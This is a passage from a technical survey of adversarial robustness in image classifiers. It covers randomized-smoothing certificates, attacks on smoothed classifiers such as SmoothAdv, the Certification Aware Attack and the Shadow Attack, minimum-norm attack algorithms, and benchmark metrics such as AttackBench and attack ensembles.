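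*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) gave the first such proof. It used differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one person's record can affect a published result. If pixels take the place of records, the same mathematics limits how much a change to a few pixels can affect the classifier's output, and a small enough effect cannot change the label. The paper's guaranteed radius was much smaller than it could have been. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify.

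### The certified radius

The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image x and returns the class that the network gives most often. Suppose the winning class A has a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up B has a share pB. Then A also wins at x + δ for every perturbation δ whose L2 norm is below

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

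where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof looks for the worst network that fits the observed shares:

1. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and those of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
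2. The worst network for A gives that label to points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. It therefore labels everything on the near side of a flat boundary A. The boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. This is an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart.
3. Moving the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). No network with the same pA can do worse.
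4. By the same reasoning, B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). A's minimum exceeds B's maximum as long as ‖δ‖ is below R.

In the example, an attacker who moves the image by 0.2 can reduce A's share from 90% to no lower than 68%. To force a tie, the attacker must move the image by at least 0.32.

The proof assumes nothing about the network's structure, so it applies to networks of any size. For the same example, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula gives a radius of only about 0.098. The newer radius is the best possible in the sense that, for any longer perturbation, some network with the same shares would change its vote. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states more generally that no method can certify a larger radius from the winner's share alone, although the runner-up's share can help. If the runner-up in the example had 5% of the votes instead of 10%, the radius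 would be 0.37.

A particular network may withstand much larger perturbations than its certificate covers, because the formula assumes a flat boundary and does not account for the curvature of real ones. If the boundary is flat, R is exactly the distance to it. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which one class occupies a slab just too thin to receive a majority of the votes at any point. The smoothed label is then the surrounding class everywhere, so no perturbation can change it. At the middle of the slab, however, the surrounding class receives barely more than half the votes, so the certified radius is close to zero.

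### Estimating the shares by sampling

Like the 2017 vote, the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 new copies, count how many the network assigns to that class, and compute a lower confidence bound on pA. If the bound is above one half, they use it as pA and one minus it as pB, which makes the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise the classifier abstains. They allow a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large.

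The number of samples limits the certified radius even if the network gives every copy the same label. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ, which the paper rounds to 4σ. The limit grows very slowly with n, from 2.46σ for 1,000 unanimous votes to 4.35σ for a million. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, no certified radius can exceed 0.95.

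In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on one consumer graphics card. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, because 100 noisy copies were enough for most images. The classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when it used 100 copies, 4% when it used 1,000 and 1% when it used 10,000.

An attacker can exploit these abstentions without leaving the certified radius R. The proof covers the exact vote, which the classifier only estimates. Just inside R, the top two classes may be nearly tied, so an attacker who moves an image there can make the classifier abstain most of the time, even though the exact vote still has the same winner.

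### Larger noise and a network trained for it

Cao and Gong's 2017 vote used a normally trained network and, on CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0115 per value. Gaussian noise of that size could certify a radius of at most 3.81 × 0.0115 = 0.044, less than a quarter of the average targeted Carlini-Wagner perturbation against their network. A useful certificate therefore needs much more noise. At σ = 0.25, the standard deviation is about 22 times as large as theirs, or 64 levels out of 255. A noise vector is then about 43 times as long as the certified radius of 0.32.

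A normally trained network has never seen images as noisy as those used in the vote, and in high dimensions the distributions of noisy and clean images hardly overlap. Cohen and colleagues, following Lecuyer and colleagues, therefore trained the network on images with added Gaussian noise. Using the same noise level σ for training and voting worked best. When the two levels differed, training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

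The noise reduces accuracy. The table below gives Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Standard accuracy is the share it labels correctly regardless of radius.

| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
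| Standard accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, their best network had a certified accuracy of 61% at a radius of 0.25. Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, no attack can change the smoothed label of those 61% of images with a perturbation within that radius. OptMargin reduced the accuracy of the 2017 vote on CIFAR-10 to 5% with an average L2 distortion of 0.246.

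Smoothing thus proves part of Cao and Gong's argument, since the certified radius sets a minimum on the adversarial noise needed to fool the majority vote. That minimum may still be too small to make the example conspicuous. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.32 corresponds to an RMS distortion of 1.5 levels out of 255. On ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to only a third of a level.

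MNIST has the opposite problem. OptMargin's average distortion there was 4.42. Certifying that distance with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 1.16, which is more than the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

### The guarantee for uniform noise

The 2017 vote also has a provable guarantee, though a weak one, in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values. Ignore the clipping of pixel values, so that the random copies fill a cube with sides 2r. If the attacker changes value i by δᵢ, the cube shifts, and the old and new cubes overlap in a fraction

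(1 − |δ₁|/2r)(1 − |δ₂|/2r) … (1 − |δₙ|/2r)

of their volume, provided no change exceeds 2r. This product is at least 1 − ‖δ‖₁/2r. The shift therefore replaces at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/2r of the votes. In the worst case, every vote lost was for the true class and every vote gained is for a single wrong class, which leaves the true class with a share of at least pA − ‖δ‖₁/2r. It keeps its majority as long as

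‖δ‖₁ < 2r(pA − ½).

With r = 0.3 and pA = 0.95, the certified limit is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and a unanimous vote would raise it only to 0.3. An attacker limited to 0.27 can change one pixel by 0.27 or all 784 pixels by 0.00034 each.

The L1 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its L2 norm. The untargeted perturbations that fooled Cao and Gong's undefended MNIST network had an average L2 norm of 1.35, so their average L1 norm was at least 4.5 times the best possible guarantee. On CIFAR-10, where r = 0.02, the guarantee cannot exceed 0.02, which is a change of five levels to one of an image's 3,072 colour values. The untargeted perturbations that fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average L2 norm of 0.11. Clipping weakens the guarantee further, because random copies of a black pixel vary over only half the usual range, so a small change to the pixel can affect almost twice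 as many votes.

The bound is exact for a change to a single pixel, so no proof based on the vote share alone can improve it. A larger certificate requires more noise or a different kind of noise. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* cites Yang and others (2020) for certificates under other noise distributions.

### Attacking the average prediction

A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, since the example it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduces such an attack, SmoothAdv. It replaces each noisy copy's vote with the probability the network assigns to the true class, averages these probabilities, and uses PGD to maximise the negative logarithm of the average within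 a fixed L2 distance of the original image.

Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that looks almost the same. They computed the cross-entropy loss for each copy and averaged the losses, taking the logarithm before averaging instead of after. Salman and colleagues say the order is crucial in practice and the earlier attack was ineffective.

Two copies are enough to show why. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.01 on the other, and the attacker can afford one of two changes:

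| | Average loss | Average probability | SmoothAdv objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.36 | 0.455 | 0.79 |
| Lower 0.01 to 0.0001 | 4.66 | 0.450 | 0.80 |
| Lower 0.9 to 0.4 | 2.76 | 0.205 | 1.58 |

The average loss rises most when the attacker makes an already misclassified copy even more wrong, but this wins no votes. SmoothAdv's objective instead favours changes that win votes. OptMargin avoids the same problem by ignoring points that the network already misclassifies.

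In practice, SmoothAdv estimates the gradient from a limited number of noisy copies and reuses the same noise at every step, as OptMargin does with its offsets. With one copy, it was weaker than ordinary PGD against the network without smoothing. It improved with more copies, up to 128, after which Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain.

In theory, Gaussian noise also gives the exact vote a usable gradient, because each label's share of the votes changes smoothly as the image moves, even where the winning label changes abruptly. Stein's lemma expresses the gradient of that share as an average of the noise vectors, each weighted by the network's output on the corresponding noisy copy, so the attacker does not need the network's own gradient. Salman and colleagues found the resulting attack quite weak, and suspect that its gradient estimates vary too much from sample to sample.

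### Training for larger certificates

Salman and colleagues also used SmoothAdv for adversarial training. At each step they attacked the smoothed classifier, added Gaussian noise to the resulting example, and trained the network to label the noisy versions correctly. The certificate still comes from Cohen and colleagues' proof, which holds however the network was trained. Training on attacks against the unsmoothed network gave noticeably lower certified accuracies.

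The 2019 results for CIFAR-10 are below. Each figure comes from the best network for that radius, so no single network achieves a whole row.

| Certified accuracy at L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv training | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv training with extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

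The extra data were ImageNet images for pre-training and unlabelled images for a later round of training. They helped mainly at small radii. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv training raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, the new networks' certified accuracies exceeded the accuracies that Cohen and colleagues' networks retained under the SmoothAdv attack. Weak testing cannot explain this improvement, because the new networks' certified accuracies are guaranteed rather than measured under a particular attack.

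An L2 certificate also covers some L∞ attacks. A change of at most 2 levels to each of 3,072 values has an L2 norm of at most 0.435, so an image with that certified radius is safe from any such change. By this conversion, the best network had a certified accuracy of 68.2% against changes of 2 levels, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier result in the comparison.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) bounds the error rate over a whole distribution of images, including unseen ones, when an attacker may perturb each image within a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies to only one image at a time. Jin and colleagues' vote adds Gaussian noise to the network's weights as well as to the image.

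The bound adds a penalty to the error rate on the training images. The penalty grows with the statistical distance between the distribution of the trained weights and one fixed before training, and shrinks as the training set grows. Both the bound and the radius depend partly on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which measure how far each matrix can stretch a vector. Jin and colleagues therefore discourage large spectral norms during training on noisy images, and report better certified robustness on a wide range of datasets with little extra time.

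The theory's practical contribution is the training method. The bound may be too loose to serve as a guarantee for large networks. In its basic form the penalty is 4√((KL + ln(6m/δ))/(m − 1)), where KL is the statistical distance, m the number of training images and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. With 50,000 images, the penalty passes 100% once KL reaches about 3,100, which a network with millions of weights can easily exceed. The theory also covers only two classes.

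### The Certification Aware Attack

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use the certificates to find smaller adversarial examples. Their Certification Aware Attack is an untargeted minimum-distortion attack. It requires the vote to return a wrong label with a certified radius above zero, since an example exactly on the boundary would have no certificate and might attract inspection. The attacker knows σ and can compute gradients through the vote by replacing each copy's hard label with a smooth approximation.

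The attack has two stages.

To find an adversarial example, the attack first computes the certified radius at the starting image and the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the top two classes. No adversarial example lies inside the certified ball, so the attack steps just outside it. For instance, with a radius of 0.32 and a safety factor of 5%, the first step is 0.336 long. The attack then computes a new certificate at the new point and repeats the process, each time stepping beyond all the certified balls found so far for the original label. Preset limits keep the steps from becoming too short or too long.

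Once the vote returns a wrong label, the attack shrinks the perturbation. The new image has its own certified ball, and every image in that ball gets the same wrong label. The attack moves back towards the original image but stays just inside the ball, so the result is certain to remain adversarial. It then computes the certificate at the new position and moves again. Because every step keeps the first wrong label found, the attack can miss a closer adversarial example with a different label.

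Cullen and colleagues compared their Certification Aware Attack with PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack (an ensemble of attacks) and DeepFool, all aimed at the smoothed classifier. They tried many settings for their own attack, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Among the settings that succeeded on more than 90% of images, they chose the one whose examples lay closest to the certified radius. If no setting did, they chose the one with the highest success rate. Each cell in the table gives the result for the Certification Aware Attack first and PGD second. The excess is the median percentage by which successful examples lie beyond the certified radius.

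| Dataset, σ | Success | Smallest example | Median L2 | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90%, 91% | 73%, 19% | 2.02, 2.17 | 82%, 96% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97%, 99% | 97%, 3% | 2.23, 2.62 | 90%, 123% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91%, 92% | 87%, 4% | 0.83, 0.92 | 56%, 72% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96%, 99% | 92%, 3% | 1.26, 1.46 | 56%, 77% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63%, 82% | 84%, 13% | 1.14, 2.05 | 127%, 211% |
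| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52%, 91% | 63%, 35% | 1.43, 3.42 | 157%, 188% |

The other attacks did much worse, with median excesses from 352% to 4,747%. The Certification Aware Attack took 0.3 to 5.2 seconds per image, compared with 2 to 51 seconds for PGD, and only DeepFool was faster.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates are close, the new attack's median distortion was 7% to 15% lower than PGD's. The much larger reductions on ImageNet are less reliable. At σ = 1.0, the new attack succeeded on 52% of images and PGD on 91%, so PGD's median includes many images on which the new attack failed, and these were probably harder. The ImageNet settings for PGD and Carlini-Wagner were also chosen using only 50 images.

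The share of smallest examples has a similar weakness. For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the paper reports 54% in its text and 63% in its table. If one attack fools 52% of images and another fools 91%, the first can have the smallest example for at most 57% of all the images fooled. If both success rates cover the same images, the 63% figure must exclude some of the fooled images.

Even with the best attack, the median adversarial example on CIFAR-10 was 56% farther from the original image than the certified radius, and on ImageNet it was more than twice as far as that radius. The nearest adversarial example lies somewhere between the certified radius and the examples the attack found. Part of this gap may come from the attack, which accepts only examples whose wrong label is certified and does not search every direction. The rest may come from the certificate, which must hold even if the decision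 boundary is flat, whereas the real boundary can be curved.

The CIFAR-10 result also gives a rough idea of how much smoothing increases the distortion an attacker needs. The median L2 distortion of 0.83 at σ = 0.5 is 3.4 times OptMargin's average against the 2017 vote, though on a different network. It is still only 3.8 levels out of 255 per value.

The attack performed less well on networks trained with MACER, a method designed to increase certified radii. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 100% at σ = 0.25 to 77% at 0.5 and 59% at 1.0, while DeepFool succeeded on every image. At the two higher noise levels, PGD's examples had a smaller median excess over the certified radius. The excess was at least 2,294% for every attack because the certified radii were about ten times smaller than in the main tests. Since MACER should make the radii larger, these networks may not be typical of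 the method.

Cullen and colleagues also tested an MNIST network with a different kind of certificate, interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer. Their attack again did better than PGD, although they had not fully explored either attack's settings.

They conclude that operators should keep certificates and vote shares secret and release only the label. Anyone who knows σ can calculate the certificate from the vote shares, and on smoothed CIFAR-10 networks the attack could still help when the attacker overestimated σ by 50%. But secrecy does little to stop the attacker in their main tests, who has the network's gradients and can run the vote and compute the certificates privately. It matters more against an attacker who must first build a substitute network. The proof still holds, because every adversarial example lies outside the certified radius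 of the original image.

### Certificates for wrong labels

A certificate guarantees that the label is stable near the submitted image, but not that the label is correct. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this with the Shadow Attack, which does not require the perturbation to have a small Lp norm. It searches for a natural-looking image with a wrong label and a large certified radius.

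If the original image has a certified radius R₁ for the true label and the altered image has a certified radius R₂ for a wrong one, their certified balls cannot overlap, because the vote would have to return two labels for any image in both. The perturbation must therefore have an L2 norm of at least R₁ + R₂.

The attack replaces the norm limit with three penalties that keep such a large change inconspicuous. The first discourages large average changes to each colour channel. The second makes the perturbation smooth by discouraging differences between its neighbouring pixels. The third discourages different changes to red, green and blue, so that the attack mostly lightens or darkens areas without changing their colour. A stricter version applies the same change to all three channels.

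The attack minimises these penalties together with the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies. Averaging losses worked poorly for Cohen and colleagues, but it suits a targeted attack that needs a near-unanimous vote. The copies that the network does not yet give the target label have the highest loss, so they influence the optimisation most.

Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack on images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The version with separate colour channels succeeded every time, and the stricter version 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radii of natural images and Shadow Attack images, with standard deviations in brackets.

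| σ | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, Shadow Attack | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | not reported | not reported |
| 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) |
| 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) |
| 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger certified radii than natural ones at every noise level, so a defender who trusts labels with larger radii more would, on average, trust the wrong labels more. At σ = 0.50, the average radii for natural and altered images add up to 1.12, so the perturbations must have averaged at least about that much in L2 norm, or 5 levels out of 255 per value, which is more than four times OptMargin's distortion.

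The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their examples have larger radii than natural images on average, but this is true only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is just 0.01. At σ = 0.50 and 1.00, their examples' radii were about 38% smaller. This may be partly because the attack tried only ten of the 1,000 classes as targets on ImageNet to save computation, whereas on CIFAR-10 it tried every wrong class and kept the best result.

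## Measuring success against perturbation size

A success rate or an average distortion alone is not enough to compare two attacks or two defences. On He and colleagues' normally trained MNIST network, OptBrittle, OptMargin and OptStrong all succeeded on every image, although OptStrong's average distortion was nearly three times OptBrittle's. Average distortion can also mislead, because it usually covers only the successful examples, which may come from images that were easy to attack.

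### Averages over successful examples

On MNIST, Cao and Gong measured an average L2 noise of 2.01 for targeted Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled the point classifier, and 0.912 for those that also fooled the vote. They tested the same examples on both classifiers, and only 0.2% of the attempts, about two in 900, succeeded against the vote. The second average is lower because those few examples had unusually small perturbations. A reader who saw the averages without the success rates would wrongly conclude that the vote had more than halved the distortion an attacker needs.

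The bias can also go the other way. For targeted FGSM on MNIST, the success rate fell from 38% to 11% under majority voting, while the average L∞ noise of the successful examples rose from 0.276 to 0.339.

Cao and Gong's criterion has this problem. They call a classifier more robust than another if an attack's success rate is no higher, its average noise is no lower, and at least one of the two has improved. By that rule, the vote is not more robust against the attack it stopped in all but two of 900 attempts, because the average noise fell. They then restate the rule so that either a lower success rate or a higher average is enough. The new rule correctly classifies the vote as more robust here, but a defence that let more attacks succeed would also count as more robust if the extra successes were on difficult images and raised the average.

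A defence can lower the average distortion of successful attacks even when it makes every image harder to attack. Suppose the smallest distortions that fool an undefended network on five images are 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.3, which average 1.2. With a defence, the attack needs 0.7 for the first image and 1.1 for the second, and fails on the other three. The average over the successes is now 0.9, a quarter lower. On the two images where the attack still works, the average rose from 0.65 to 0.9.

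The median works better if failures are assigned a larger perturbation size than any success. It is 1.0 for the undefended network, but the defended network has no finite median because the attack fails on more than half of the images. Like a success rate at a fixed budget, though, a median describes only one point in the distribution.

### The robustness-perturbation curve

The robustness-perturbation curve ρ(ε) gives the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when the attacker can distort them by up to ε. An image counts as correct at ε if its smallest successful distortion is larger than ε. For the five images, the curve falls in steps. Each range in the table includes its lower end.

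| Distortion allowed, ε | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60% | 80% |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | 40% | 60% |
| 1.4 to 2.3 | 20% | 60% |
| 2.3 and above | 0% | 60% |

The defended curve is never below the undefended one, so the defence helped or did no harm at every budget. The success rate of a fixed-budget attack is one minus the height of the curve at that budget. The median perturbation size is the point where the curve first falls to half or below.

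The area under the curve is the mean smallest distortion. Each of N images contributes a strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to that image's smallest distortion, and the N strips together make up the area. For the undefended network, adding up the stairs gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.2,

the same as the average. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack has a distance of zero and adds nothing, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy.

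Failed attacks keep the defended network's curve at 60% however large ε becomes, so the area under it grows without limit. The areas for both networks must therefore be measured up to the same ε. Up to ε = 2.3, the area is 1.74 with the defence and 1.2 without it, which ranks the two networks correctly.

These areas depend on the attack. Any attack gives only an upper bound on the true minimum distortion, so the measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it. If a better attack fooled the defended network on the remaining three images at distortions of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.4, the area up to 2.3 would drop from 1.74 to 1.36, and most of the defence's apparent benefit would disappear. For a smoothed classifier, certified radii give a lower bound on the true curve.

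### Faster searches for the smallest perturbation

Much of the Carlini-Wagner attack's running time goes into searching for its weight c. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

Their attack, DDN, does without c. It sets the length of the perturbation directly and uses the gradient only to choose its direction. Each iteration works as follows:

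1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a fixed length and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the network already mislabelled the image before this step, shorten the permitted length by a factor of 1 − γ. Otherwise, lengthen it by a factor of 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the permitted length and clip the pixels to valid values.

DDN scales the gradient and uses only its direction, so cross-entropy works as a loss even though its gradient is tiny near clean images. Once the search is crossing back and forth over the decision boundary, each pair of one increase and one decrease multiplies the perturbation's length by 1 − γ², so the perturbation gradually shrinks. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images in under 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and report better results for untargeted attacks.

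DDN still crosses the boundary repeatedly, so Zhang and colleagues designed Boundary Projection to move along it. The attack first takes steps of increasing size along the gradient of the loss until the label changes. While the image stays misclassified, the attack moves at right angles to the gradient, which reduces the distortion but leaves the loss about the same. If the image returns to the true class, the attack steps along the gradient again to leave it.

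Boundary Projection also produces images with whole-number pixel values. Rounding changes the length of a perturbation, so the attack adjusts the size of each step until the rounded perturbation has the intended length. This adjustment matters most when perturbations are as small as OptMargin's on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues report that Boundary Projection produces less distortion in 20 iterations than DDN, which needs 100 on ImageNet.

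FMN, which Pintor, Roli and colleagues introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), extends the approach to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the algorithm as alternating between lowering the distortion limit, as long as the image is adversarial, and looking for a misclassified image within that limit. The limit starts at infinity so that the first steps are unrestricted. The 2021 paper claims consistently smaller perturbations only for L0 and L1, while for L2 and L∞ FMN only rivals other attacks.

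ALMA and PDPGD are named after augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual optimisation methods, which adjust the weight on a constraint during the search instead of fixing it beforehand. σ-zero uses gradients to minimise L0, the number of changed values, even though this count itself has no useful gradient.

The newest of these solvers, APGDmin, adapts APGD, a fixed-budget version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Scionis and colleagues (2026) gave each image its own budget, which changes during the attack. The first budget is an estimate of the distance to the boundary, calculated as if the network were linear. The attack then shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful distortion so far after each success, and expands it after each failure. From time to time, it halves the step size and restarts from the best example.

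### AttackBench and the optimality index

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different networks, software and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searched for the smallest ε that worked. It kept the smallest successful perturbation from any point in the run, because some implementations return only the last one.

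To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first build a best-known curve from the smallest distortion that any of the attacks found for each image. Let ε₀ be the distortion at which this curve reaches zero, and let B be the clean accuracy times ε₀, which is the area if every attack fails. The attack's optimality on that network is

(B − area for the attack) / (B − area for the best-known curve),

with both areas measured up to ε₀. It equals 1 if the attack matches the best-known distortion on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. Averaging over the networks gives the attack's overall score.

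Suppose the best-known distortions are those of the undefended five-image example, so ε₀ = B = 2.3 and the best-known area is 1.2. Another attack finds distortions of 0.6, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.4 for the first four images and fails on the fifth. Its area is 1.28, and its optimality is 1.02/1.10, or 93%.

The failure on the fifth image did not lower the score, because the index ignores everything beyond ε₀ and that image's best-known distortion is ε₀. A single very resistant image can also inflate every attack's score. If the fifth image needed a distortion of 10 instead of 2.3, the same results on the other four would give a score of 99%. An attack can therefore score close to 1 despite large relative errors on easy images.

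On CIFAR-10, the best overall scores were 98.4% in L0 (σ-zero), 93.2% in L1 (PDPGD), 92.9% in L2 (DDN and APGD, tied), and 97.6% in L∞ (a version of APGD that tries several target classes). FGSM scored 62.9% in L∞, even with the search over ε. The better of two low-scoring DeepFool implementations reached 40.6% in L2.

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack was not among the top five on either dataset, but Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it to fit the limit. Its ranking therefore reflects how well it performs with little computation, and it may perform much better with unlimited time.

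Nearly all the leading attacks scale or project the gradient, so its original size does not determine the step size. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. APGD scored 90.9% in L1 on CIFAR-10 with its original code but about 26% with another library. That library defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance too soon.

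### Attack ensembles and the choice of budget

No single attack in AttackBench found the smallest perturbation for every image, so in July 2026 Scionis and colleagues combined attacks into ensembles and kept the best result for each image. They tested the ensembles on 30 adversarially trained networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm.

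The ensembles could include any of seven solvers, each with optional random restarts or target classes. An algorithm built them on 17 of the networks by repeatedly adding the passes that gained the most optimality per pass. It used budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and each larger ensemble extended the smaller one. The L2 ensembles do not include DDN, one of AttackBench's best single attacks in that norm. An ensemble gains most from attacks that succeed where its other members do badly, so the best individual attack may add little.

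Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the other 13 networks. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence at one fixed distortion, and many researchers use it as the standard test. The table shows the number of networks on which the largest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the ensemble removed than AutoAttack, on average, at AutoAttack's usual distortion.

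| Norm | Whole curve | Usual distortion | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack is clearest in L2. On one ImageNet network at an L2 distortion of 3, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated the network's robustness by at least 4.8 points. In L∞, the norm used to train most of these networks, AutoAttack was slightly better at its usual distortion and averaged at most 6,691 passes per image.

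The whole-curve comparison slightly favours the ensembles. AutoAttack tests one distortion at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten distortions per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

The curves also show how much a ranking of defences depends on the chosen budget. In AutoAttack's results for L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the distortion varied. For L∞ on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places.

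One CIFAR-10 network, trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, keeps 58.9% accuracy under attacks with an L2 distortion of 0.5. Another, trained on L∞ attacks alone, keeps 70.3%. The first network becomes more robust than the second at larger distortions, but a defender who expects attacks of about 0.5 should still choose the second.

Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index that needs no reference budget. They build an ideal curve from the largest distance measured for each image across the different networks. A network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal one. The first network in the example scores 60.4% and the second 59.5%, the reverse of their order at a budget of 0.5.

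The denominator is the same for all networks in a given norm, and the area extends far enough to include every image's distance. If the attacks succeed on every image, the index therefore ranks the networks exactly by their mean smallest distortion. This is the usual average without the bias from leaving out failed attacks. The index still implies a choice of budget, because it counts each additional unit of distortion equally, even when the change is large enough to alter what an image shows.

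The index also depends heavily on the norm. The network that ranks first in L∞ on CIFAR-10 is sixteenth of 20 in L2.

Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by testing a new defence with the smallest ensemble first. If its curve lies below an established defence's curve from the largest ensemble, the evaluator can reject the new defence, since more passes can only lower its curve. This is a reasonable rule for a benchmark, but it does not prove that the new defence is weaker, because the established curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack could lower it.

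### Classifiers that vote at random

All these measurements assume that an image has one label. A vote over random copies can return different labels for the same image, so Sharad and colleagues argue that a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer has a clear meaning. In their evaluation, the attacker submits each image to the randomised classifier, and success is defined over those submissions. A defence is effective if it significantly reduces the success rate or makes the attacker use a larger distortion to reach the same rate. Comparing distortions at equal success rates avoids the bias in Cao and Gong's averages.

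The number of votes affects the result. Suppose the classifier has a 55% chance of giving each noisy copy of an altered image the true label, and otherwise gives it one particular wrong label. A vote over 100 copies, as in He and colleagues' tests, returns the wrong label about 16% of the time. With 1,000 copies, as in Cao and Gong's, this falls to less than 0.1%. An attacker who submits the same image ten times has about an 83% chance of getting at least one wrong label with 100 copies, and under 1% with 1,000.

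The smallest successful distortion also depends on how often the label must flip. The table gives the share of copies that must be assigned to a single wrong class under three definitions of success, calculated with the normal approximation.

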